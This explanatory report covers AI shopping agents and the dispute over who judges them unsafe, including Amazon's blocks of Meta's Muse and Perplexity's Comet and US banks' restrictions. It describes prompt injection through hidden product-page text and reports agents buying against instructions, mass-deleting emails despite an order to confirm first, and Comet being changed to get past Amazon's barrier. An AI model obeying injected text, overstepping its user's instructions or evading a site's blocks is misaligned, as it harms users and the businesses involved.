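# Who should decide that an AI agent is unsafe to transact with, and when the check should happen

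## How an AI agent makes a purchase, and what can make it unsafe

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes steps for a user, such as logging in to a website, filling a cart or paying. A chatbot can recommend a pair of shoes, but an agent can also order them. Several companies now offer agents to consumers. Perplexity, an AI search company, has one in its Comet browser, and Meta launched Muse in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* cites an estimate by the data firm Sensor Tower that people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by late October.

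These agents mostly work on websites and in accounts that companies built for humans, and the companies disagree about whether to allow them. Amazon and several large US banks have begun turning outside agents away, while Walmart is giving them access. The disagreement is partly about who should judge whether an agent is unsafe to deal with (the shop or bank, the user, or some common standard) and partly about when they should do so.

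### One pair of running shoes

A user tells her agent to buy running shoes in her size for at most $150. Her request goes first to the agent provider, the company that builds and runs the agent. The provider's software passes the request to a language model along with other material, such as standing instructions and her profile, and the model's output may include a call to a tool. *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani et al., 2026) identifies the tool call as the point where the agent moves from producing text to taking an action, such as searching the web or running a script. The agent reads the result, picks a next step, and repeats the process until the shoes are in a cart. The provider can log all of this, including the user's exact words and every page the agent read, and can halt the agent at any step.

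The platform, here an online shoe shop, comes next. It sees an account, a browsing session, a cart and a delivery address, but not the sentence that mentions $150. It can refuse the login, end the session or decline the order, and it has kept that power partly because agent purchases tend to finish at the shop's own checkout. Payments Dive reported that OpenAI tried letting people complete purchases inside ChatGPT, then decided to let merchants use their own checkouts instead.

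A payment provider then supplies or processes the payment details. According to Business Standard, Muse pays through Link, a wallet owned by the payments company Stripe, with a one-time card that hides the user's real card number. The payment provider sees the amount and the merchant, and can withhold the card or reject the charge. The request then goes through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, whose rules bind everyone else in the chain. It ends at the card issuer, the bank that gave the user her card, which approves or declines the charge. The issuer knows her spending history well, but it typically learns little more about this order than that a shoe shop is requesting $149.95.

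The user may see almost nothing while the agent makes a purchase, and may learn of it only when the item arrives, unless the agent stops to ask her. She can refuse approval when it asks, and she can cut off its access.

Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a case in which someone asks an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer records an order from the customer's account, the agent provider records the instruction not to buy, and the payment service records a charge. All of these records can be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

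One response is to give every party its own check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are signed records of what the user allowed. In the running-shoe example in *Agents of Commerce*, the agent prompts the buyer to set a maximum price, a size and a colour. AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the agent as a potential attacker. It requires the merchant to verify that the agent may buy the items, the supplier of the card details to verify that the agent may use them, and the merchant's payment processor to verify that the details cover this particular checkout.

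Every step of a purchase can be valid for the party checking it while the transaction as a whole departs from what the user authorised. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe this pattern in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*. They modelled AP2 and three other protocols in Tamarin, a program that either proves a security property or produces a sequence of events that breaks it, and found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies across 86 cases. Most of this evidence concerns the protocols' specifications. The researchers confirmed ten representative findings with working demonstrations or similar tests, but these don't show that thieves use them.

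### Six things "unsafe" can mean

The shoe order can go wrong in at least six ways, and people use the same word for all of them.

The agent may be an impostor. A program declares its name in a line of text that it sends with its request, so another program can easily call itself Muse when it visits a shop. Business Standard reports that Cloudflare, which provides security for a large part of the web, therefore wants firmer evidence, such as a cryptographic signature or a published network address, before it counts a bot as verified.

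An agent can also be genuine but lack the user's authority. Suppose she connected it to her shop account in the spring for one errand and then stopped using it, but an old scheduled task still runs and orders the shoes. The shop has little reason to object. Luitel points out that many services accept an access token, a piece of data that stands in for the user's permission, which she may have approved weeks before the purchase.

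An agent that has authority can also violate its instructions, by paying $180 or ordering the wrong size. This seems to be common. When Visa tested 22 AI models from 12 laboratories, shopping agents failed in about 43% of runs, according to NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox?*. In more than half of those failures, they bought something that did not match the customer's requirements. Wrong purchases therefore occurred in over a fifth of all runs, though the test tasks may have been harder or easier than real requests. Telling an agent to be careful does not reliably prevent mistakes. Stewart Gloster and colleagues recount how Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an agent to "confirm before acting" on her inbox, but it started deleting emails en masse.

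An agent sometimes overspends because the shop doesn't publish the full price. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) examined 330 merchants with online stores and could determine the full price, including all charges, from the published terms at only 18 of them. If the shoes cost $145 and the page omits shipping and tax, an agent cannot tell whether they fit a $150 limit, so it can either stop or guess.

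Prompt injection lets an outsider steer the agent. The language model receives both the user's request and the contents of web pages as text, and it can mistake a sentence on a page for an instruction from its user. A dishonest seller could hide a line in a product description telling shopping agents that the customer has already chosen this pair of shoes. The agent might then buy worthless shoes for $149, from the right account and within the spending limit. Stewart Gloster and colleagues cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of conditions that make an agent vulnerable: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. A shopping agent probably needs all three to do its job. A signed mandate does not remove the danger. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) summarises an attack study of AP2 by Debi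 and colleagues, in which the cryptography remained secure but injected text manipulated the agent's reasoning before the mandate was signed.

The user in all of these cases is honest, but she could instead be a fraudster with a stolen card who wants forty pairs to resell. An agent that follows instructions more accurately would not prevent the fraud and would be a better tool for it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that malicious use becomes harder to address when agents act anonymously, and they propose ways to tie an agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it.

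Finally, the purchase may harm a third party. The user asks her agent to keep the last pair in her size in the cart while she decides, so other shoppers cannot buy it. The RealReal, a second-hand luxury goods site, reserves an item for 20 minutes when a shopper puts it in a cart. To demonstrate the problem, reporters at The Verge used Muse agents to keep items on hold for hours, as Yildirim (2026) describes in *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents*. A person could do the same by hand, but would have to come back every 20 minutes.

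No party in the chain is placed to observe all six:

| What is wrong | Who is best placed to notice | Who is likely to see an ordinary order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impostor | Platform, if real agents prove their identity | Card network, card issuer |
| No authority from the user | User | Platform, card issuer |
| Exceeds instructions | User, agent provider | Platform, payment provider |
| Prompt injection | Agent provider, or a platform that scans its own listings | User, card issuer |
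| Fraudulent user | Card issuer, payment provider | Agent provider |
| Harm to a third party | Platform | User, card issuer |

The agent provider comes closest to seeing all the relevant information, since it can hold both the user's instruction and the pages the agent read. But a program that falsely identifies itself as Muse never touches Meta's systems, and a provider has little way of knowing that a card is stolen. The shop can see that a cart has held the same shoes all afternoon, but it doesn't know that the user's limit was $150. The user knows the limit but will probably never read the hidden line in the product description.

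### Why the platform often cannot see the agent at all

Platforms often do not know that an agent is present, although the table assumes they do. The usual reason is credential sharing, in which the user gives the agent her username and password, the agent signs in as her, and the platform sees only the user. Search Engine Journal's *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways* quotes Walmart as saying that under this arrangement purchases by the customer and by the agent "appear together, without any differentiation". Bank of America has told customers never to share a login with an agent, and warned that they are responsible for what follows if they do.

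One worry is that the agent provider gets hold of the customer's password. Amazon said that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials; Meta replies that Muse cannot see passwords and keeps them in secure storage. Password managers can help. 1Password, for example, now fills the login directly into the sign-in form once the user approves, so the agent never receives it. Another worry is that the platform cannot tell who is acting, and hiding the password from the agent does not fix this. Search Engine Journal notes that 1Password's announcement leaves open whether the website can tell that an agent signed in.

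*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login, calls this impersonation and contrasts it with delegation. Under delegation, the agent shows that it is acting for a particular user, within stated permissions, and remains distinguishable from her. A service then has to establish separately that the software is what it claims to be and that the user meant to give it these permissions, neither of which a shared password can show.

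Agents that work inside the user's own browser raise the same difficulty even when nobody hands over a password. In tests by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues, an assistant operating the person's browser sent the browser's ordinary identification, while the other test programs identified themselves as automated. Neither of the self-identified programs could read the home page at 105 of the 555 merchant sites (19%), and the share was 43% among the 35 travel sites. Ordinary browsers presumably get through at most of those sites. If so, agent providers have a commercial reason not to disclose that their product is automated.

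Platforms that try to identify agents by their behaviour also catch agents they did not mean to stop. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that Walmart's human-verification prompts have interrupted Muse, even though Walmart is one of Muse's retail partners. Walmart says it did not intend this.

### When a check can happen

Someone could catch a bad shoe order at four points. At registration, before the agent may buy anything, someone judges the agent or its provider once. At login, the platform decides whether to admit this session. Before each action, someone checks the step the agent proposes, such as placing this order for $149.95. Afterwards, the user or one of the companies reviews what happened and tries to put it right. For this last stage, Chan and colleagues discuss incident reports and rollbacks, which are ways to undo an agent's actions.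 AP2 describes how the signed records can serve as evidence in a dispute, but leaves dispute resolution outside its scope.

The timing of a check limits what it can find. A check at registration can expose an impostor, but neither it nor a login check can reveal an instruction that a seller hides in a product page a week later. A check on the order might catch a $180 charge against a $150 limit, if the checker knows the limit. It could still miss the hoarding at The RealReal, because each addition to a cart looks harmless and the damage comes from repetition. A review after the purchase can use the most information, but it happens after the payment has gone through.

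### Who decides, and at which moment

That leaves open who should judge whether an agent is unsafe to transact with, and whether they should do so at registration, before every action, or only before some actions.

Who decides whether an agent is unsafe and when the check happens are separate questions. A platform can restrict specific actions as well as access. For example, The Paypers' *eBay limits third-party AI agent access* explains that eBay's user agreement prohibits tools that place orders without human review. Walmart's planned Agent Profiles would split the decision between the platform and the customer. Customers would register each agent as a separate profile within their account, a step Walmart designed, and then choose between approving every purchase and setting a spending limit, such as $100.

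Common standards vary in the same way. AP2 requires a merchant to verify the user's mandate before completing a checkout, so the check applies to the action. In India, the National Payments Corporation is working on a registry to verify and monitor agents that pay through UPI, the country's instant-payment system. Business Standard reports that it has also drafted a protocol, now on hold, that could let agents make small payments without the user approving each one. In the United States, the AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of what they do, which mostly helps with review afterwards. A legislature could instead require the user's confirmation before any payment above a set amount and let each shop decide which agents may register.

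## The case for letting the platform decide

Platforms believe that the company whose system an agent enters should decide whether to let it in. Amazon and several large financial firms have defended parts of this view in statements, earnings calls and terms of use. Together, they argue that a platform owns the system, sees all the traffic on it, is accountable to all its customers, and cannot tell an agent using a shared password from a thief.

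### The argument, premise by premise

A shop does not have to serve everyone a customer sends to buy for her. When Amazon blocked Muse, an Amazon spokesperson said that apps which buy from other businesses should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). The spokesperson added that food delivery apps and online travel agencies normally need a business to opt in before they sell its goods.

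The owner also pays to run the system. In July 2025, a JPMorgan Chase employee complained in a memo that data aggregators, which connect bank accounts to outside apps, were "massively taxing our systems". Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan’s Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025) reports that the bank received 1.89 billion third-party requests in June, and that customers initiated only 13% of them. These requests were for data, not payments, but an agent that checks a balance around the clock would add the same kind of load.

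Owning the platform gives a shop a stronger claim to decide which agents may use it than it gives a bank. A shopper whom Amazon turns away can buy her shoes elsewhere, but a bank holds money it owes the customer, so she might reasonably expect some say in how she sends the bank instructions.

The claim about traffic is that some problems only show up across many accounts. A user sees what her own agent does, and Meta can see what Muse does, but a bank sees every agent session on its own systems. If agents followed a hidden instruction on a popular website to pay the same stranger, the bank could notice 200 similar transfers in an afternoon, while each user would see only one. Banks have already noticed some odd behaviour. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* relays a report by the news site Axios that agents had contacted banks' customer service centres,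 and that some had apparently acted independently of their users' instructions.

A platform also has to consider customers who never chose to use an agent, and who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* reports that Rick Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, said neither the firm nor the client can control an outside agent, and asked "who's liable?" if something goes wrong. Some mistakes are hard to reverse. "There's really no undo button on a wire transfer," Danny Lohrfink, a co-founder of the financial planning company Wealth.com, says in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*.

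The claim about passwords is probably the strongest of the four. National Law Review (2026) explains that an agent which logs in with a customer's password gets all her permissions, has no limits of its own and leaves no separate record. Sharing passwords also defeats multi-factor authentication, where a bank asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. Suppose someone logs in from an unfamiliar computer at 3 a.m. with the right password and code, adds a new payee and sends $900. This could be a thief or an agent paying a plumber. If the bank lets such sessions through because many customers now use agents, it will also let more thieves through.

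However, the platforms sometimes overstate this. Amazon recognised Muse, and Schwab counts the agents it blocks, so platforms can evidently identify some agents that do not announce themselves. But they can't easily establish whether the customer sent the agent and what she asked it to do. The premise also supports a narrower rule than "no outside agents". It is a reason to refuse shared passwords, but it would be a much weaker reason to refuse an agent that used its own name and had its own limited permissions.

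So far the banks' case rests mostly on harm they expect. Gulf News notes that neither Axios nor Reuters confirmed any customer losses from the activity they described, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not observed rogue agents on its systems. This could mean the blocks work, or that few people have tried to bank through an agent.

### Amazon's block of Muse

Amazon began blocking Muse on the night of Sunday 20 September 2026, twelve days after Meta launched it. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026), published on the technology site GeekWire, first reported the block. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which its customers had agreed. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the Amazon store from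 Muse, but Meta declined, according to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times.

Search Engine Journal (2026) lists the three reasons Amazon gave GeekWire: Meta never told Amazon that Muse would access its store, Muse does not identify itself when it browses, and it "appears to capture and store customer credentials". SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its marketplace* adds that Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their requests to the site. Amazon also worried that Muse could see account pages and purchase histories.

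Meta does not seem to have answered these points directly in the first days after the block. It had said in its launch announcement that Muse cannot see passwords, as Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* notes. Search Engine Journal describes the design behind that claim. Each user gets a virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in software on a server. A storage service inside that machine holds the password, and the agent handles only a stand-in for it. Another component swaps in the real password as the request leaves for the website.

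Amazon and Meta could both be right about the facts. Muse stores credentials, as Amazon suspected, but according to Meta the language model never reads them, so a malicious web page could not trick the model into revealing them. Search Engine Journal had found no independent check of Meta's claim by 22 September, and Amazon had published no evidence that the storage was unsafe.

Amazon's claim about identification is better supported, because Meta had said much the same. In its engineering description of Muse, Meta told users that the agent's browsing "will appear as your activity". Muse uses an ordinary Chromium browser, so the website records what looks like a normal customer session.

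This is also why Amazon couldn't rely on robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors may fetch from a website. Each rule in the file applies to a named program, and Meta's documentation gives no such name for Muse. Search Engine Journal checked Amazon's file on 22 September and found 99 named agents barred from the whole site, including three of Meta's other programs. A rule for Muse might not have worked anyway. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that robots.txt is not legally binding and that a bot can ignore it.

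Amazon had also sued Perplexity over its Comet browser, but in August an appeals court threw out the order Amazon had won. That left the Conditions of Use, which bind the shopper and not Meta. All three of Amazon's complaints are about Meta's conduct, but Amazon is enforcing an agreement with its own customers, so the customer learns that she has broken the rules.

### What the banks refuse and what they still allow

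News reports and legal summaries count the banks' refusals differently. National Law Review reports four hard blocks between 13 and 20 October 2026, but its table lists only three, at JPMorgan, Schwab and Citigroup. The fourth bank in the table, Wells Fargo, has new terms that allow agents at the customer's own risk and reserve the right to cut them off. The table omits Bank of America, whose restrictions are covered in The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026), and Morgan Stanley, whose block became public on 22 October. Adding these two to the three blocks in the table gives five firms that refuse agents in some form.

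Sources also differ on dates. National Law Review, citing a Bloomberg interview, dates Schwab's refusal to 16 October, but *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk* (Pan, 2026) reports that Wurster had announced it on an earnings call two days earlier. The dates below show when each policy became public, though some of the blocks were already running by then.

| Firm | Public by (2026) | What it blocks | What stays open |
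| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October | Outside agents that log in as the customer; transfers and bill payments by agents | Read-only access through Plaid or a similar connector |
| Charles Schwab | 14 October | Unauthorised agents that log in for clients | A planned connection for balances and research, without transfers |
| Bank of America | 14 October | Agents moving money out of consumer deposits | Reading balances through authorised connectors |
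| Citigroup | 16 October | Agents that log in or transact inside its digital banking | Limited read-only access through certain providers |
| Morgan Stanley | 22 October | Third-party agents on its platforms | No exception announced with the block |

Read-only access lets an agent see account data, such as a balance, without changing anything or moving money. According to The Paypers (2026), a connector such as Plaid holds the JPMorgan customer's credentials and passes on the data, so the agent never logs in. The agent could warn a customer that rent is due and her balance is low, but she would have to make the transfer herself.

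JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank would not allow "just any outside agent" inside, which suggests that some agents might eventually get in. The bank's spokeswoman told CNBC that it does not currently let third parties obtain customers' credentials and log in for them, because this is not safe, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*.

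Schwab plans to offer its connection through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications use outside data and tools. International Business Times' *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that the limits would come from the permissions Schwab sets. MCP does not itself make a connection read-only.

The number of blocked agents at Schwab seems small. Wurster said that he gets a daily report on them and that "it's not many", according to Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls*. International Business Times quotes him as putting attempts by the major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, which is very few for a firm with $13.3 trillion in client assets. Wurster thinks people are not yet using agents this way for their finances. But his count would miss any agent that Schwab mistakes for a customer.

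Bank of America presents its restriction as temporary. The Paypers reports that the restriction will last while the bank works out who is liable for payments that an AI system authorises. Brian Moynihan, the bank's chief executive, says in International Business Times' *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* that the bank is working with AI providers to make sure a human authorises money leaving an account.

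The common distinction between agents that read and agents that act has a reasonable security basis. JPMorganChase's *Securing agentic AI* argues for lighter guardrails on confined, read-only agents. It reserves the strongest controls for agents with all three traits in its version of the "lethal trifecta", one of which is the authority to act outside the system. Read-only access still carries some risk because an agent can leak what it reads, and a customer can't take back a leaked account history, just as they can't take back a wire transfer.

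On 13 November The Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan was blocking agents from shopping with its customers' credit card numbers, even when the customer had supplied the number. But agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup with customers' permission, according to PYMNTS, which covers the payments industry. Stripe's one-time cards also worked for agent purchases, although merchants complained that they counted as commercial cards and cost more to accept.

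Two of these issuers, Bank of America and Citigroup, restrict agents inside bank accounts but approve their card purchases. That may be because customers can dispute a card charge more easily than they can recover a transfer. JPMorgan sells much the same product but reached a different decision, so a user's ability to shop through an agent can depend on which card she carries.

### What a platform gains by refusing

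One objection is that platforms make money by keeping agents out. An agent that compares prices or interest rates for its user may take her business to a competitor, and a platform that stands to lose from this is not a neutral judge of whether the agent is safe.

Banks' cheap deposits are at stake. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, warned in September that AI assistants could move household cash from checking accounts, which pay about 0.1% on average, to accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. According to The Paypers, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings.

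This is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because it assumes that the banks would have to pay 3% on every dollar, including money customers keep for next week's bills. Charlie Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, called the prospect of an AI-driven exodus "completely overdone". According to Pan, he reasons that high-rate accounts have existed for years and anyone can already move money into one online.

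Scharf is right that people can move their money to accounts that pay more, but most don't, and an agent would remove the small effort that stops them. Lohrfink says in The Daily Upside that most people would tell an agent to keep looking for the best place for their $1,000 if it were that easy, and that the friction preventing this leaves cash in banks that can lend it out at higher rates. Banning agents from making transfers preserves much of that friction. An agent with read-only access can tell the user that she is losing $400 a year in interest, but she still has to open the other account and move the money herself.

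The banks are also building their own agents. JPMorgan is piloting Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves their money to maximise yield, according to The Paypers. Bank investors worry that Muse might offer a very similar service. Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley, which answers questions and performs some administrative tasks.

Earlier disputes over account access followed a similar pattern. JPMorgan objected to the volume of requests from data aggregators, and in September 2025 Plaid agreed to pay for customer data, as Bloomberg's *Plaid to Pay JPMorgan for Customer Data Amid Industry Feud* (2025) reports. A fee is a reasonable response to the load on the bank's computers, but it does not by itself make access safer.

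The same year, Schwab and Fidelity made some customers change logins they had shared with outside platforms. Financial advisers used these platforms to work on clients' workplace retirement accounts. Both firms cited security. The chief executive of Pontera, one of the platforms, called this an "anticompetitive power grab" and accused Fidelity of pushing customers towards its own advisers, according to The Daily Upside's *Schwab Requires Customers to Update Login Credentials Shared with Third-Party Platforms*.

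Amazon's commercial interest is at least as clear. It made more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, and Search Engine Journal quotes GeekWire as saying that this business "depends on people browsing its pages and seeing sponsored products". An agent looking for size 8 running shoes under $150 has little reason to consider a sponsored pair at $170. Amazon also has competing products. It launched Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, and its Buy for Me agent buys goods from other companies' websites. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* adds that outside agents threaten Amazon's direct relationship with shoppers and its control of the data that drives sales.

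Refusing agents costs Amazon little for now. The Business Times notes that people mostly use them to research products and still make the purchases themselves. If people start buying through agents, the agents could send them to other shops, and Amazon would lose sales and advertising revenue.

### The platforms' answer

The platforms can reply that a danger can be real even if they have a commercial motive for acting on it. A bank that expects disputes with customers over stolen money has a financial reason to prevent theft, which also benefits customers. JPMorgan's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, also plays down the competitive threat. In NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan's AI Restrictions Explained*, he describes agents as an extension of the competition that banks have faced for years, both for deposits and from financial technology firms. He says JPMorgan's objection to credential sharing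 is also old. The bank has long opposed screen scraping, in which software logs in as the customer and copies what is on the page.

Some of what the banks do fits this defence. If they wanted only to keep customers ignorant of better rates, they would also cut off read-only access, which lets an outside agent see how much idle cash someone has. JPMorgan's block on card numbers is also hard to explain as fear of losing deposits, because buying shoes with a credit card doesn't move savings to a competitor. The bank could have another commercial reason, such as wanting agents to pay only through channels it controls.

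Banks can also argue that fast withdrawals are a safety problem. Sløk calls his scenario an "agentic bank run", in which software pulls out deposits in search of higher returns and banks lose the cheap funds they lend out. The Paypers reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. But this argument is about the stability of banks, and by its logic an agent is dangerous for doing what its user asked. A bank that relies on it should not describe the block as protecting that user.

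### Telling a safety refusal from a commercial one

Outsiders cannot observe these companies' motives directly, but the companies' conduct gives some evidence of them. A platform that refuses an agent for safety reasons should name a fault that the agent's provider could fix, hold its own agents to the same test, and give outside agents some way to gain approval.

JPMorgan's stated reason is fairly good. It objects to agents logging in with a customer's credentials, and an agent that gets its data through Plaid avoids this and can still read a balance. Amazon's reasons are specific too, but an agent that addressed them might still be barred. The 99 agents barred in Amazon's robots.txt file, including GoogleAgent-Shopping, all have names that Amazon can recognise, so identifying itself would apparently just make an agent easier to block. Some of these bans have another purpose. An independent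 analyst quoted in Digiday's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* thought that Amazon wanted to stop AI companies from training models on its data. That explains a ban on a program that collects training data, but it poorly explains a ban on a shopping agent.

Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, meets part of the standard Amazon sets for Muse. Amazon says Buy for Me identifies itself and lets brands opt out, which means it may shop anywhere until the owner objects. But Amazon's spokesperson defended the block on Muse by appealing to businesses' right to opt in, which would keep an agent out until the owner agrees. Amazon seems to hold Meta's agent to a stricter rule than its own.

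The banks have a better excuse for treating their own agents differently. JPMorgan can run Smart Cash without a shared password, and it can set the tool's limits, record its actions and switch it off. But Smart Cash could also misjudge a customer's bills and move money she needs for rent. A fair policy would let an outside agent make the same transfer if it accepted the same limits and record-keeping.

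Most of these companies give agents no route to approval. JPMorgan has said it is committed to secure connections for agents but has given no date for letting them act. Schwab's planned connection will not let agents move money. PYMNTS reports that Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers, which looks like the most serious attempt among the five. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in April that the company was talking to agent providers about improving a shopping experience in which agents often got prices wrong. Amazon has not published a standard that agents could meet to gain access. Some companies charge for entry. According to *划清界限*, from the Chinese technology site ITHome, Yelp admits only agent providers that pay.

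Businesses already have a way to let others act on their bank accounts. Theo Wasserberg, a managing director at the financial technology company Embat, points out in ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026) that corporate banking relies on mandates with defined limits, approval by two people and a record of who authorised what. He expects agents' access to start narrow and widen as they earn trust. A bank could offer consumers similar mandates, such as one that lets an agent pay three named utility companies up to $200 a month each.

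Meta may soon provide a more direct test of Amazon's motives. National Law Review reports that Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy, which would tell a company that a personal agent is acting for a customer. If Muse identified itself and Meta had Muse's password storage independently audited, two of Amazon's three complaints would be much weaker, and Amazon could settle the third by agreeing terms with Meta. If Amazon still refused to deal with Muse and gave no new reason, a commercial motive would become much more likely.

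### How far competition law reaches

Competition law gives a rejected agent provider limited help. In the United States, even a dominant company acting alone is generally free to choose whom it deals with. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a company that ran three of the four ski mountains in Aspen and had ended a profitable joint ticket with its smaller competitor without a convincing business reason. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court placed that case at or near the outer limit of liability.

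Meta would find it hard to fit Muse into this exception because Amazon had no earlier arrangement with Muse to withdraw from and would give security as its business reason. Anyone suing a single bank would also have to show that the bank has monopoly power, which would be hard because customers have many banks to choose from.

European law leaves more room to challenge a platform's refusal. In a 2025 case about Android Auto, Google's system for using apps on a car's display, the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company can break the law by refusing to make its platform work with another company's app. This can apply even when the app could survive without the platform, provided that the company built the platform for others to use. The company may still refuse if access would compromise the platform's security or integrity. A European court might therefore have to examine whether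 a security reason is genuine, but it is unclear whether a shop open to human customers counts as a platform built for other companies' software.

The law treats an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone much more strictly than one company's decision to refuse. Several financial firms announced similar restrictions within a few days in October, but the timing does not prove an agreement. It has an ordinary explanation, since JPMorgan and Schwab were both holding their quarterly earnings calls that week, and Dimon was answering an analyst's question about rogue agents.

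## The case for letting the user decide

A customer can shop on Amazon in Chrome or Safari, and use a password manager or a screen reader, without asking Amazon first. Perplexity and several civil liberties groups think an AI agent is another such tool. In their view, anyone allowed to act on a site may choose the tools she uses there, so the user should judge whether an agent is safe enough to shop for her.

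Amazon challenged this view in November 2025, when it sued Perplexity over the agent in its Comet browser. By December 2026 each side had won some rulings, but the most important one decided only the narrower question of who "accesses" a website when an agent does the clicking.

### The agent as a tool

Perplexity compared Comet's agent, which the court papers call the Assistant, to Apple's Safari browser. Safari can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout, and nobody treats Apple as the buyer. Perplexity applied the same reasoning to password-protected pages such as the checkout. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), Perplexity argued that any intent to enter those pages belongs to the user, because the Assistant acts at her direction.

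People who build browsers have long thought this way. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, describes a browser as the user's agent and notes that web standards bodies tell designers to put users' needs first. A shop can arrange its page as it likes, but the user can block the ads or translate the text. An agent that skips sponsored products and ranks the rest by her preferences gives her more of this control. She also chooses to use the agent, since she has to download Comet first.

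The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* in support of Perplexity, together with Mozilla and three other organisations. In it, McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) argue that a legal rule against Comet would also let websites forbid password managers and screen readers. They also worry about prices, because Amazon's own assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon, while an outside agent can check other shops. Companies have used anti-hacking law against comparison tools for decades, and the brief cites an estimate that the loss of airfare comparison costs consumers $7.3 billion a year. When Amazon sued, Perplexity said, "Amazon doesn't care, they're more interested in serving you ads" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

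The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, filed a second brief. In *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union*, Karr, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) argue that a service "stands in the user's shoes" when it opens, at her request, only what she is allowed to open. They mainly want to protect journalists and researchers, who use similar software to study platforms. Reporters at ProPublica, for example, used a program that posed as an ordinary Amazon customer and found that Amazon's rankings hid the best deals from many shoppers. If Amazon could choose its visitors' software, it could block programs that reveal such practices.

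The argument is strongest for a purchase like the running shoes. The user could have bought them herself, and if the agent picks an ugly pair, the mistake affects only her. The argument gets weaker as the agent does things she could not do herself, or as its mistakes affect other people.

### Amazon's complaint

Amazon traces the dispute to November 2024, when a Perplexity tool called "Buy with Pro" placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity itself managed, according to Retail Insight Network. Perplexity released Comet in 2025, and Amazon detected the agent in its store that August.

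Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it, according to the complaint as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, sent a cease-and-desist letter on 31 October, and sued four days later.

Much of the dispute concerned the user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome. Amazon wanted the string to show when the Assistant was at work, which would also have let Amazon block it.

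Educated Guesswork does not object strongly to Comet's use of Chrome's user-agent string. Websites often withhold features from browsers they don't recognise, so browsers imitate one another, and Chrome's string contains the names "Mozilla" and "Safari". This is a reasonable defence of a new browser that wants pages to display properly, but a weaker one of Comet, because Amazon had told Perplexity that it did not want the agent in its store, and the Chrome string helped the agent stay there.

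Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond the access it had, and obtained information by doing so. It also had to show at least $5,000 of losses within a year.

### The March injunction

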